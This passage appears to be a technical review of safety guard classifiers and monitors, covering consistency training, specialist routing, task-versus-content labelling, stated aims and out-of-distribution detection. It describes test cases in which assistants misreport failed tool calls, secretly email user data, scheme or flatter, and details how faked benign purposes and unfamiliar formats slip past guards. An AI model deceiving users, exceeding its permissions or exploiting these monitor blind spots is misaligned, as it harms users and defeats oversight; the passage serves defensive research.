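Some flips may be correct, because not every paraphrase keeps the meaning. The evaluation pairs "Don't let anyone in." with "Prevent any unauthorized access." Training narrowed the gap between the larger Llama Guard's scores for these sentences, from 0.21 and 0.90 to 0.12 and 0.44. But the sentences give different instructions, because only the first excludes people who are authorized. Pinneri and Louizos checked the model that filtered the paraphrases against human ratings of sentence pairs, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because only about a quarter of the test pairs met the standard. If 80% of the candidate paraphrases met it, the same error rates would make about 96% of the accepted pairs similar enough.

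### From wording to whole formats

Pham and colleagues extended the approach from wording to whole formats. They sampled 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets. A language model modified so that it would not refuse then wrote further versions of these cases.

| Format | Training texts |
|---|---|
| User prompts | 1,000 |
| Assistant responses | 496 |
| Conversations | 1,000 |
| Single-agent logs | 3,992 |
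| Multi-agent logs | 1,994 |

A multi-agent log records several agents working together, such as a researcher and a reviewer. The two kinds of agent log together make up 71% of the texts, and almost exactly half of these logs are unsafe, so a classifier gains little in ordinary training from using this format as a shortcut.

The versions match each other only loosely. The instructions for writing them require "one new safety case" and forbid copying the source's content. In the published example, the source is a harmless answer to a question about giving a good presentation at work. In one new version, an agent deletes all of a user's presentation files. In another, a group of agents puts confidential budget figures into slides. In a third, an assistant advises hiding evidence of bias from investors. All three are unsafe, and they share only the subject of presentations with the source. A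 strict match for the flatmate request would instead show an agent reading the flatmate's messages.

### Three losses

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and called the result UniGuard-0.6B. They replaced its written verdict with a small classifier that takes a weighted average of the last layer's activations. Training minimizes the sum of three losses.

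**The classification loss** is the ordinary one. If $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label $y_i$ of text $i$, the loss over a batch $B$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \log p_i(y_i)$$

**The contrastive loss** brings versions of a case together. The model turns each text into a list of 256 numbers, $z_i$, scaled to length 1, so that the product $z_i^\top z_j$ measures how similar two texts are to the model. For text $i$ and a version $p$ of the same case with the same label, the loss is

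$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)}$$

The sum covers the other texts in the batch. Each batch has 16 pairs, so a text normally has one match and 30 non-matches. The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss. Suppose the flatmate question is compared with only two texts, its own tool log at a similarity of 0.8 and an unrelated text at 0.7. The fraction is then 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. If the two similarities were swapped, the loss would be 1.64.

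The contrastive loss treats harmful texts from different cases as unrelated, so it does not train the model to represent all harmful texts similarly. Because versions of a case share a topic, the model can lower the loss considerably by recognizing topics. On held-out data, a text's closest match came from the same case 43% of the time with the contrastive loss and 18% without it. This is good evidence that the model now relies more on topic and less on format, but it does not show that the model groups texts by harm.

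**The calibration loss** compares a guard's confidence in one version with its performance on the others. Let $c_i$ be the probability of the verdict it chose for text $i$, and $r_i$ the average probability it gives to the correct label on the matching versions. The loss for text $i$ is

$$0.2\,\max(0,\; c_i - r_i - 0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\; r_i - c_i - 0.05)^2$$

Suppose the guard gives the correct label, "unsafe", a probability of 95% for the question and 60% for the log. Its confidence in the question exceeds its reliability on the log by 0.35, which adds a penalty of 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. Its confidence in the log is too low by the same amount, which adds half that penalty. The penalty for overconfidence is larger because a system acts on confident verdicts without review.

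The formula can reinforce a wrong verdict. If the guard gave the log a 20% probability of being unsafe, it would be 80% confident in the wrong verdict, "safe". Because that is below its 95% confidence in the correct label on the question, the loss would push it to be even more confident that the log is safe. At these values, the classification loss pushes the other way about 250 times as hard, so the effect is negligible.

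### Where the 45-point gain comes from

Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks. ATBench contains logs of agents using tools. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduced PolicyGuardBench, which has about 60,000 examples. Each example pairs an agent log with a written policy, and the guard must decide whether the agent broke the policy. DynaBench tests the same judgment on conversations, with policies that change from one example to the next. The table gives F1 for UniGuard, for versions trained without some of the losses, and for three specialist guards with about 4 billion parameters each.

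| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| Classification and calibration | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 |
| Classification and contrastive | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| UniGuard, all three losses | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| AgentDoG, for agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
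| PolicyGuard, for policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 55.5 |
| DynaGuard, for user-written policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 | 65.1 |

UniGuard's average is 45 points higher than its base model's. Ordinary training on the rewritten data accounts for 32 of those points. The contrastive loss adds 13.5, and adding the calibration loss as well lowers the average by half a point. On its own, the calibration loss lowers the average by 7.5 points, perhaps because it reduces confidence in correct verdicts whenever the guard fails on the matching version.

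The 32-point gain comes from training the guard on thousands of safe and unsafe agent logs and from its new classification layer. It does not depend on matching, since the classification loss treats each text separately. A useful control would train on the same number of logs from unrelated cases, with the same balance of labels. The contrastive loss uses the matches, but its exact form seems unimportant. Replacing it with a plain consistency loss, much like the one for paraphrases, gave an average of 68.4, and a loss that compares three texts at a time gave 69.1. Pulling all unsafe texts towards one point and all safe texts towards another gave only 49.6, probably because harms differ too much from one another.

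The gain on ATBench is hard to interpret. The benchmark has 497 unsafe and 503 safe logs (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *ATBench*), so a guard that flagged every log would have an F1 of 66.4, the same as UniGuard's. Pham and colleagues do not report precision or recall, so UniGuard may be flagging nearly everything. Much of the 20-point rise from the contrastive loss on this benchmark could also come from a change in how readily the guard flags logs.

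UniGuard's confidence scores contain some information. Its F1 was 75.0 on the 73% of logs where it was most confident. Flagging every log would give that F1 only if 60% of those logs were unsafe, compared with half of the full set. AgentDoG's higher score has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues report that it has a recall of 88.9% but a precision of 59.2%, so it flags about 60% of the safe logs. The version of Qwen3Guard they tested caught 0.4% of the unsafe logs.

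The improvement in calibration is clearer. Average calibration error fell from 43 points to 8. It fell to 33 with the classification loss alone, and to 18 when Pham and colleagues replaced the calibration loss with temperature scaling. They also used their own data to choose a confidence cut-off at which the guard decided at least 80% of cases and deferred the rest. At this cut-off, UniGuard decided 73% to 78% of cases on the three benchmarks, while the version without the calibration loss decided only 34% to 42%. That version was more accurate on the cases it decided, with an F1 of 87.5 on ATBench, but the two versions decided different shares of the cases, so these F1 scores do not show which is better at identifying its own mistakes.

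The training did little harm elsewhere. Across eight standard tests on prompts and responses, F1 fell by an average of 0.35 points.

### How new the test formats were

Pham and colleagues describe ATBench as new only in layout, because the training data already contained agent logs. The other two benchmarks are new because they come with a policy. None of the three tests a broad type of format that was absent from training.

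The ATBench logs average about 3,950 tokens, roughly four times as many as the training logs, and some contain a risk that takes effect only several turns after it appears. But language models wrote most of the material in both sets. Both sets also describe unsafe logs by the source of the risk, the agent's failure and the resulting harm, with 14 types of failure in each. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic logs like those generated for UniGuard may simplify what real agents do.

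Pham and colleagues come closer to testing an unfamiliar format in the paper's appendix, where they retrained the guard several times, each time leaving one format out of the training data. Leaving out prompts, responses or conversations changed F1 by less than half a point on every benchmark, as expected, since Qwen3Guard had already learned to judge such text. Leaving out single-agent logs lowered F1 from 66.4 to 62.4 on ATBench and from 64.8 to 60.5 on PolicyGuardBench. Leaving out multi-agent logs lowered those scores to 63.1 and 63.2.

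These losses may be small because the other kind of agent log always remained in training, and both kinds contain tool calls, tool results and a sequence of steps. Testing whether matched training carries over to a new type of format would require removing both kinds and training only on prompts, responses and conversations. If F1 on agent logs still stayed near 66 with a reasonable false-positive rate, matched training would have taught the guard something that does not depend on format. A fall back towards 10 would mean that the gain came from seeing agent logs in training.

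### Specialists instead of one guard

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue against using one guard for everything. Different harms need different decision boundaries, and in their view a single model that learns all these boundaries blurs them. For example, an agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule of agent safety but may not fit any definition of harmful content.

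Their system, RouteGuard, first uses a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard model as a router to identify the kinds of harm a text may contain. Small specialist guards then check for those harms, and the system combines their results. The five specialists cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. If the router identifies no harm, the text passes without a further check, so the specialists cannot catch harm that the router misses in an unfamiliar format.

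Mo and colleagues tested RouteGuard on GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 texts that they assembled from nine datasets and relabelled. They kept two of the datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, out of training. The table gives F1 scores for classifying texts as safe or unsafe.

| Guard | Familiar datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| Single Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 |
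| Single Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| RouteGuard 4B | 91.5 | 66.1 |
| RouteGuard 8B | 91.5 | 66.3 |

Routing made almost no difference on familiar datasets. On held-out datasets, RouteGuard did far better than the single Qwen3Guard models, which belong to the same family as its components. But a single Llama Guard fine-tuned on the same data did just as well, so one model can learn these boundaries. RouteGuard had a clearer advantage in naming the kind of harm, with an F1 of 53 across all categories on the held-out datasets, compared with 46 for Llama Guard. Neither held-out dataset contains agent logs, so they test new sources of chat text more than new formats.

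The strongest result for specialists is in agent safety, where a 0.6-billion-parameter specialist scored an F1 of 94.4. Single guards scored 80.6 at the same size and 83.1 at 8 billion parameters. But Mo and colleagues calculate category scores only on unsafe texts, so if most unsafe agent logs in GuardZoo have the agent safety label, a guard could score well by recognizing the layout of a log. On social risks, single guards outperformed specialists by about 2 to 3 points at 4 and 8 billion parameters.

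Mo and colleagues also report that specialists make it easier to extend a guard to new kinds of harm. When they fine-tuned single guards on one kind of harm after another, the guards got worse at naming the earlier kinds. RouteGuard held up better because its existing specialists stayed unchanged. But each time they added a specialist, they retrained the router on a 20% sample covering every kind of harm so far, while the single guards trained only on the new kind. Giving the single guards the same sample would have made the comparison fairer.

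UniGuard's results also partly support using specialists. Choosing the best specialist for each benchmark would give an average F1 of 78.1, compared with UniGuard's 68.7. Most of that difference comes from PolicyGuard's 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark created by PolicyGuard's developers. When Pham and colleagues added material based on that benchmark's training data, UniGuard's score there rose to 70.3, still well below PolicyGuard's. Enlarging UniGuard to 8 billion parameters raised its average by only half a point. But PolicyGuard's F1 on ATBench was 7.1, so sending a text to the wrong specialist can produce very poor results.

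A good specialist guard may also need little data. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes guards for agent logs that were trained on about 1,000 examples, selected by estimating how much each would influence the trained model. Their accuracy on tests of agent logs is comparable to GPT-5.4's, although their training used no loss term linking different formats. For a developer who only has to judge agent logs, choosing good examples may be more useful than matching them with prompts and conversations.

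RouteGuard and UniGuard mostly address different problems. RouteGuard divides the work among specialists by kind of harm, because the rules differ, while UniGuard combines formats in which the same rule should apply. A developer could train each specialist on several formats, though neither paper tests this. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes another way to teach one guard several boundaries, by asking different questions about the same text. For a violent message, the correct answer is "yes" if the question is whether it promotes violence, and "no" if the question is about a kind of harm the message does not contain. Training on matched formats instead teaches the guard to keep its answer the same when only the format changes.

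## When the task should change the verdict

Training on matched versions of a case helps only if every version should get the same label, and changing the task sometimes changes the correct label. Suppose a moderator pastes a hateful post and asks whether it breaks a forum's rules. In another conversation, a user asks a model to write such a post, and the model produces the same text. The two conversations share most of their words, but the model creates a hateful post only in the second.

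A guard that had to give both conversations the same probability of harm $p$ could do no better than guess. Its loss on the pair would be

$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. UniGuard avoids this problem because Pham and colleagues pull together only versions that have the same label. The developer still has to decide which versions those are.

### Content and task

The harm in a request depends on the supplied content and on what the task does with it.

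| Supplied content | Task adds or passes on harm | Task does neither |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: a post insulting a classmate | Translate it for the classmate's page (unsafe) | Check whether it breaks the forum's rules (safe) |
| Harmless: the classmate's holiday post | Rewrite it to mock the classmate (unsafe) | Translate it for a friend (safe) |

A guard that classifies only the supplied content gets two of the four cells wrong, because it flags the moderator's request and allows the request for mockery. A guard that classifies only the type of task also fails, because translation appears in both columns.

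Someone who follows a translation of dangerous instructions can do the same damage as someone who follows the original. Checking a post against a rule, by contrast, produces only a verdict. The harm from a summary depends on how detailed it is. A one-line summary of a guide to reading a flatmate's messages can leave out every step, while a detailed one may be easier to follow than the guide.

### Harmful text in ordinary tasks

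Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, measured how often chat models pass on harmful material. They generated 2,500 texts with a model trained to comply with every request, and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's Moderation classifier flagged. They then combined each text with nine ordinary tasks and gave every combination to nine models, collecting 12,213 answers from each model. They used the same classifier to determine which answers were harmful.

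| Task | Main source of the answer | Harmful answers, average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Supplied text | 51.2% |
| Summarization | Supplied text | 40.0% |
| Polishing | Supplied text | 31.9% |
| Explanation | Both | 35.2% |
| Story writing | Both | 32.5% |
| Extension | Both | 26.8% |
| Dissemination | Model's own knowledge | 14.5% |
| Style writing | Model's own knowledge | 9.5% |
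| Topic writing | Model's own knowledge | 7.1% |

The rate of harmful answers ranged from 4% for Llama 3 to 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a rate of 36%, higher than the 22% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

These rates are for models' answers, so they do not show how often a filter would miss the requests. The Moderation classifier flagged fewer answers for topic writing, but that doesn't make the task safer to allow. Topic writing asks for new posts about an invented ethnic group on the supplied text's topic, which could create more hateful material than translation does.

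The choice of classifier may also exaggerate the differences between tasks. The classifier had already flagged every supplied text, so it was more likely to flag answers that stayed close to those texts than answers in new words. It agreed with human annotators on about 81% of a sample of 600 answers, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Chu and colleagues did test filters in a smaller experiment with 94 hateful texts and a translation task. With any of four filters in place, at most 5.3% of the requests led to a harmful answer, so the translation instruction itself did little to hide the harm. The rate rose sharply for three of the filters when ordinary news passages surrounded the text. However, none of the nine tasks was a moderation request, so a filter that flagged every hateful text regardless of the task would have made no mistakes. The experiment covers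 the top-left cell of the table but not the top-right one.

Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop when it encounters such material, as a professional translator would. They cite a code of ethics that requires translators to refuse work that could harm the public interest. That rule is reasonable when an unknown user submits a weapons guide, but a court may need a threatening letter translated as evidence. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that refusing too much could become a problem with milder material, such as an explanation of what a slur means, but say it did not arise in their study because the texts were severe.

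Labelers should therefore not mark an example safe just because it contains the word "translate", or unsafe just because it contains a hateful passage. A training set needs examples of all four combinations of task and content. When Chu and colleagues read 500 entries from hh-rlhf, a public dataset for training chat models, they found none that resembled a translation task. If a guard's training data has the same gap, the guard can't learn from it which tasks pass on harm.

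The models could often recognize the harm when told to look for it. On the 94 hateful texts, an instruction to check the text for safety before translating cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 100% to 28%, and kept the rate below 5% for five other models. Nobody tested the same instruction with a moderation task, where it might have caused needless refusals.

### Judging the task separately from the content

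One way to make a guard use both kinds of information is to ask it for two judgments. In *Verifying Intent and Harm*, Thota, Lei and colleagues (2026) separate generative tasks, which create new content, from regenerative tasks, which transform existing content by translating, summarizing or analysing it. They note that filters often block regenerative tasks without good reason, but that a regenerative task can still be harmful, such as translating a bomb-making guide.

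The system uses three copies of a language model with different instructions. The first, the Task Analyst, classifies the request and checks it for a harmful aim. The second, the Safety Analyst, checks the model's answer for harmful content that someone could use, such as working code or detailed steps. The two analysts then receive each other's assessments and may revise their own. The third copy makes the final decision, and under its instructions, detailed harmful steps outweigh a harmless-looking task.

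| System | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task Analyst alone | 77.9% | 10.8% |
| Safety Analyst alone | 89.1% | 17.2% |
| Block if either flags | 94.1% | 22.1% |
| Block only if both flag | 70.4% | 4.2% |
| One model that reasons before its verdict | 84.1% | 11.6% |
| Full system | 91.8% | 6.2% |

The full system catches more than either analyst alone and raises fewer false alarms, which a change of threshold could not explain. The simple rules reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. The improvement seems to come from resolving disagreements case by case, though the system also uses about 1,740 tokens per case, nearly twice as many as the single reasoning model. Thota and colleagues recommend the system as a second check for uncertain or high-risk cases.

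There is less evidence for translation and summaries. The harmless test prompts came from OR-Bench, XSTest and a third set of innocent requests that resemble jailbreaks. None of these sets focuses on transforming supplied text, so the 6.2% figure is weak evidence of how often the system would block a moderator.

### Writing the user's aim before the verdict

A single guard can also learn to identify what the user wants before it judges the harm. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students read 1,275 difficult prompts, describe each user's goal in one sentence and label the prompt. One prompt casts the model as a sharpshooter in a lawless future, then asks for help hitting targets in the video game PUBG. The annotator wrote that the user wanted tips on improving their aim in a video game, and labelled the prompt completely safe.

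Ferrao and colleagues then fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B to output only the label and another to write the aim and then the label. On two datasets from other sources, F1 was 0.668 for the first and 0.750 for the second. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 0.631 when asked for a label alone, so adding the aims to the training raised F1 more than training on the labels alone did. The researchers chose the learning rates on the same two datasets, which makes both fine-tuned scores somewhat optimistic.

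A written aim can still be wrong or have no influence on the verdict. In some false alarms on real user messages, the fine-tuned model correctly described a harmless aim but still labelled the message harmful. Ferrao and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning, which generates several answers to a prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In one version, an answer scored well if its label and layout were right. In the other, a judge model also checked whether the answer described the aim much as the human annotator had.

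| Benchmark | F1, rewarded for the label | F1, rewarded for label and aim |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| XSTest | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| ToxicChat | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.798 | 0.809 |
| Average | 0.818 | 0.836 |

The average gain of 1.8 points comes almost entirely from XSTest and ToxicChat, and F1 fell on two of the benchmarks. XSTest contains innocent questions with alarming words, and knowing the aim should help most with those. The training prompts came from the same project as WildGuardTest, so that benchmark is more familiar than the others.

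Another of the paper's results is weaker than it sounds. Ferrao and colleagues trained small models to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones, in 12 pairings. They compared reasoning without an aim, with a machine-written aim and with a human-written aim. Reasoning with an aim did best in 9 pairings, but two of the three conditions include an aim, so one of those two would come first in about 8 pairings by chance.

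These tests support the idea that identifying the aim helps with misleading wording, but they all use single user prompts rather than documents, conversations or agent logs.

### Supplying the policy as text

Different rules can also reverse a verdict, even when the content and task stay the same. A comedy forum may allow a joke that mocks a friend, while a school forum may forbid it. One guard should be able to handle both forums if its input includes the policy and it applies that policy.

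Guards do not always use the policy they are given, as Sadhu and colleagues found with compliance rules. If nearly all of a guard's training examples follow similar policies, it can classify them correctly without using the policy, by memorizing which content those policies forbid. It has then overfitted to those policies and will apply the old rules when an operator supplies new ones.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image guards, describes a way to prevent this. Its training data includes 1,908 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair use the same image, but one comes with a policy that forbids it and the other with a policy that allows it. The data also includes reworded versions of the policies. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same answer to both examples in a pair, so it gets half of them right. These pairs are the opposite of UniGuard matches, because the image stays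 the same while the correct label changes.

Such pairs could still leave a shortcut in the policy text. If the blocked half of each pair always comes with a strict-sounding policy, a guard can learn to block whenever a policy sounds strict, without checking the image. To remove this shortcut, each policy also needs examples it allows and examples it forbids.

Adding policies without changing the rest of the training has a narrower effect. The policy examples raised UniGuard's score on PolicyGuardBench but hardly changed its scores on the other two benchmarks. Pham and colleagues conclude that policy text alone does not solve the problem of unfamiliar formats.

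*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* reports a more encouraging result. Its guard for web agents, PolicyGuard, was about 93% accurate in the four domains used for training and 90.8% accurate in a fifth that the researchers held out. They take this as evidence that the guard does not depend on domain-specific features. But all five domains come from the same benchmark, so the test cannot show whether the guard relies on features they share. PolicyGuard did poorly on ATBench, which suggests that its accuracy drops more on logs from a different source.

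### Faked and misread aims

If a guard relies on the user's stated aim, attackers can lie about it. For example, anyone can claim that a phishing email is for staff training. A guard that instead infers the aim from the prompt may get it wrong, because the prompt often doesn't contain enough information.

Thota and colleagues address the first worry by also checking what the model produces. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite 8,413 harmful prompts so that each appeared to serve education, research or defense while asking for the same thing. The Task Analyst alone missed 28.6% of these attacks, the Safety Analyst alone missed 16.4%, and the full system missed 7.3%. The full system missed 8.9% when further claims of a good purpose were aimed at its final decision.

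The ranking is plausible, but the figures should be treated with caution. A rule that blocks only when both analysts flag a case must miss every case the Task Analyst misses, so its miss rate should be at least 28.6%, but Thota and colleagues report 24.1%. The analysts must have given different verdicts in separate runs, so small differences between systems mean little. An attack counts as successful only if the target model produces harmful content, so that model's refusals probably make every system look better.

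A convincing phishing email looks the same whether a trainer or a criminal asked for it, so checking the answer can't distinguish the two requests. Blocking on the answer alone denies the trainer's legitimate request, but letting a stated purpose override the block allows a criminal to get the email by claiming to be a trainer. An operator must either use information from outside the text, such as a verified account, or accept one of these errors.

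Ferrao and colleagues address fakery differently. Their annotators described what the user was trying to obtain and left out the cover story, and they trained the guard to do the same. This helped only partly. On two of three test sets, the first fine-tuned version's errors were mostly missed harms, often because its description of the user's aim followed the cover story. Further training, including examples of wrong aims to avoid, corrected many of the errors, but about 30% of them remained under every method.

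Ferrao and colleagues' data also support the second worry. Two annotators agreed only moderately on whether prompts were safe or harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers reply that they deliberately chose borderline prompts and that the labels still improved training. With everything else unchanged, F1 on other data rose from 0.800 with the prompts' original labels to 0.811 with the new ones, and to 0.822 with the aims added. Uncertain aims can thus be useful in training on average, but they are a weaker basis for a decision about one user.

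### Which changes keep the label

The most practical test is to compare the results if the model completed each version of the request. The reformatted request keeps the original label if, under the same policy, both versions would give someone the same harmful content or ability, or cause the same harmful action. If the new format would make the result more or less harmful, the reformatted request needs a new label.

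| Change | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New wording with the same meaning | Keep | The answer serves the same use |
| Unrelated documents added | Keep | The request still has the same result |
| Agent log converted from prose to JSON | Keep | The agent took the same actions |
| Unverified good purpose added | Keep, if the requested output is the same | Anyone can claim it |
| Request for instructions changed to translating them | Keep, if the translation contains the usable steps | The reader gets the same ability |
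| Writing an insult changed to checking one against the rules | Relabel | The answer is only a verdict |
| Agent that acts changed to one that refuses | Relabel | The harmful action never happens |
| Different policy | Relabel | The rule itself has changed |

The row on unverified purposes makes faking a purpose much less useful. If a guard is trained on the same request with and without a claim that it is for staff training, and both versions have the same label, the guard learns to ignore the claim. The drawback is that honest users' explanations also make no difference unless the operator can confirm them.

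Developers should check the pairs before training on them. Thota and colleagues used a second model to confirm that each rewritten attack kept its harmful aim and category and added no new steps. On 1,000 rewrites that two people also reviewed, the model's output matched their final judgment 91.7% of the time. When the task changes, annotators should label each version without seeing the other, because copying the original's label would hide any difference between the two. Pairs with the same label can go into a consistency or contrastive loss. Pairs with different labels belong in ordinary training, where the guard can learn which differences matter. Pairs that annotators cannot agree on should stay out of the consistency loss.

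## Flagging formats the classifier has not seen

Developers can only make matched versions in formats they know about. As a fallback for other formats, they can use out-of-distribution detection, also called novelty detection, which adds a second score that measures how far an input departs from the training data. The system can then send unusual inputs to a person or a stronger model even when the guard labels them safe. Deferring only low-confidence cases would not be enough, because a guard can give a wrong label with high confidence when the format is unfamiliar.

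### A benchmark with deliberate gaps in the training data

This approach is hard to test on existing guards because their large safety training datasets may already contain the test formats. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, instead trained their own guards on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD, has 85,164 labelled training conversations built from the prompts in hh-rlhf. They left several known kinds of failure out of this data and used them to build seven test sets. The table gives the recall of a guard based on Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

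| Test set | What the assistant does | What is new | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | Gives harmful answers like those in training | Nothing | 90.8% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers encoded or disguised requests | Format | 46.3% |
| Missing tools | Misreports failed or nonexistent tool calls | Format and harm | 0.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | Takes harmful actions without telling the user | Format and harm | 2.8% |
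| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | Format and harm | 0.0% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning | Harm | 37.1% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | Harm | 49.9% |
| Controlling | Steers the user into harmful behavior | Harm | 82.7% |

The paper's average recall of 38.8% includes the familiar harm, and the average falls to 31.3% across the seven unfamiliar sets alone. Recall was highest on the controlling replies, which may not be entirely new to the guard. An automated check matched 7.8% of the guard's training conversations to the description of that test set, although Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to the checker's mistakes.

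Feng and colleagues set each method's threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, but this does not limit false alarms on unfamiliar ones. Statistical methods can guarantee a false-alarm rate, but the guarantee that Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues study in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) requires the examples used to set the threshold to come from the same distribution as the texts being monitored.

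### Tool calls as a sign of safety

In one missing-tools example, the user asks for a playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. In a hidden-tools example, the user asks whether 17 is prime. The assistant emails the user's conversation log and profile data to someone, then answers correctly without mentioning the email.

The guard flagged 0.6% of the missing-tools conversations, compared with 1% of ordinary harmless chats. Feng and colleagues explain that tool calls in the training data always succeed and come with a safe label, so the guard learned that tool calls are safe. Invariant risk minimization would not remove this rule either.

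Alternatively, the guard may detect harm from content typical of chat replies, and the tool log may contain nothing similar. Researchers could test this by placing a familiar harmful reply inside a tool log. If the reply's score fell sharply, the layout would be the cause.

The jailbreaks come closest to changing only the format, because the assistant still gives harmful answers of a familiar kind. But jailbreaks are deliberate attacks, so the 46.3% is a poor estimate of recall on formats that arise in ordinary use.

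### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

**Perplexity** measures how well a language model predicts a text. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict the safe training conversations, including the user's messages, so that unusual conversations would get a high perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the standard formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

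If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If five of the tokens instead have a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 2.43 for a text of 100 tokens but only to 2.04 for one of 1,000, which is almost the same as for a normal text. The same dilution affects probes on long inputs. In the paper's examples, surprising words appear throughout a sycophantic reply but make up only a small part of a deceptive tool log.

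**Mahalanobis distance** uses the guard's activations. Feng and colleagues took the final layer's activations at the last token of each safe training conversation and calculated their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A new conversation with activations $h$ gets the score

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Suppose the training data is two-dimensional, with its mean at (0, 0), a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, and no correlation. A conversation at (6, 0) is two standard deviations from the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2. One at (0, 4) has a Mahalanobis distance of 4, even though it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance. The measure gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data varies less.

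This adjustment can make a large difference. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used numerical representations from a text-embedding model to compare 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance.

### Adding novelty to the guard's score

Feng and colleagues combined the two kinds of score in a weighted sum:

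$$S_{\text{combined}} = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}$$

They chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not lower recall on familiar harm. The following invented scores show how the sum works with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a threshold of 5.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless chat | −4 | 60 | 2 | Pass |
| Familiar harmful chat | 4 | 60 | 10 | Flag |
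| Harmful tool log | −4 | 95 | 5.5 | Flag |
| Harmless chat in a new language | −4 | 95 | 5.5 | Flag |

The distance corrects the guard's mistake on the tool log but causes a false alarm on the last chat. The next table gives the actual results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard. The third column averages the two tool-call sets and insecure code, and the fourth averages scheming, sycophancy and controlling replies. The last column gives the share of 500 harmless conversations that were flagged after machine translation into Swahili.

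| Method | Jailbreaks | Tools and code | New harms in chat | All seven sets | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 46.3% | 1.1% | 56.6% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Five guards, highest score | 48.4% | 0.2% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 61.1% | 0.1% | 64.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 64.7% | 4.3% | 63.1% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both detectors | 70.0% | 1.2% | 67.0% | 39.2% | 97.8% |
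| Guard and a prompted uncertainty score | 52.5% | 4.0% | 57.9% | 34.0% | 1.1% |

With both detectors, the paper's average rises from 38.8% to 45.7%, and the average for the seven unfamiliar sets from 31.3% to 39.2%. Almost all the gain comes from sets where the guard already caught a substantial share of the harm. Recall on tools and code stays near 1%, although a fallback would be most useful for these formats. The gain also depends on the threshold, since at 0.5% false positives instead of 1%, the best combination adds only about 2 points to the paper's average.

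The five-guard ensemble was meant to flag unfamiliar inputs when its guards disagreed, but the guards were trained on the same data and their scores were highly correlated. If all five treat a tool call as a sign of safety, taking the highest score does not help.

Feng and colleagues also report that a small model with detectors can match a much larger guard. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both detectors averages 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version alone. Those averages include familiar harm. On the seven unfamiliar sets, the larger size raised recall by 7 points, and the detectors raised the small model's recall by 8. Enlarging the guard does not add the missing kinds of failure to its training data, whereas the detectors add a different signal.

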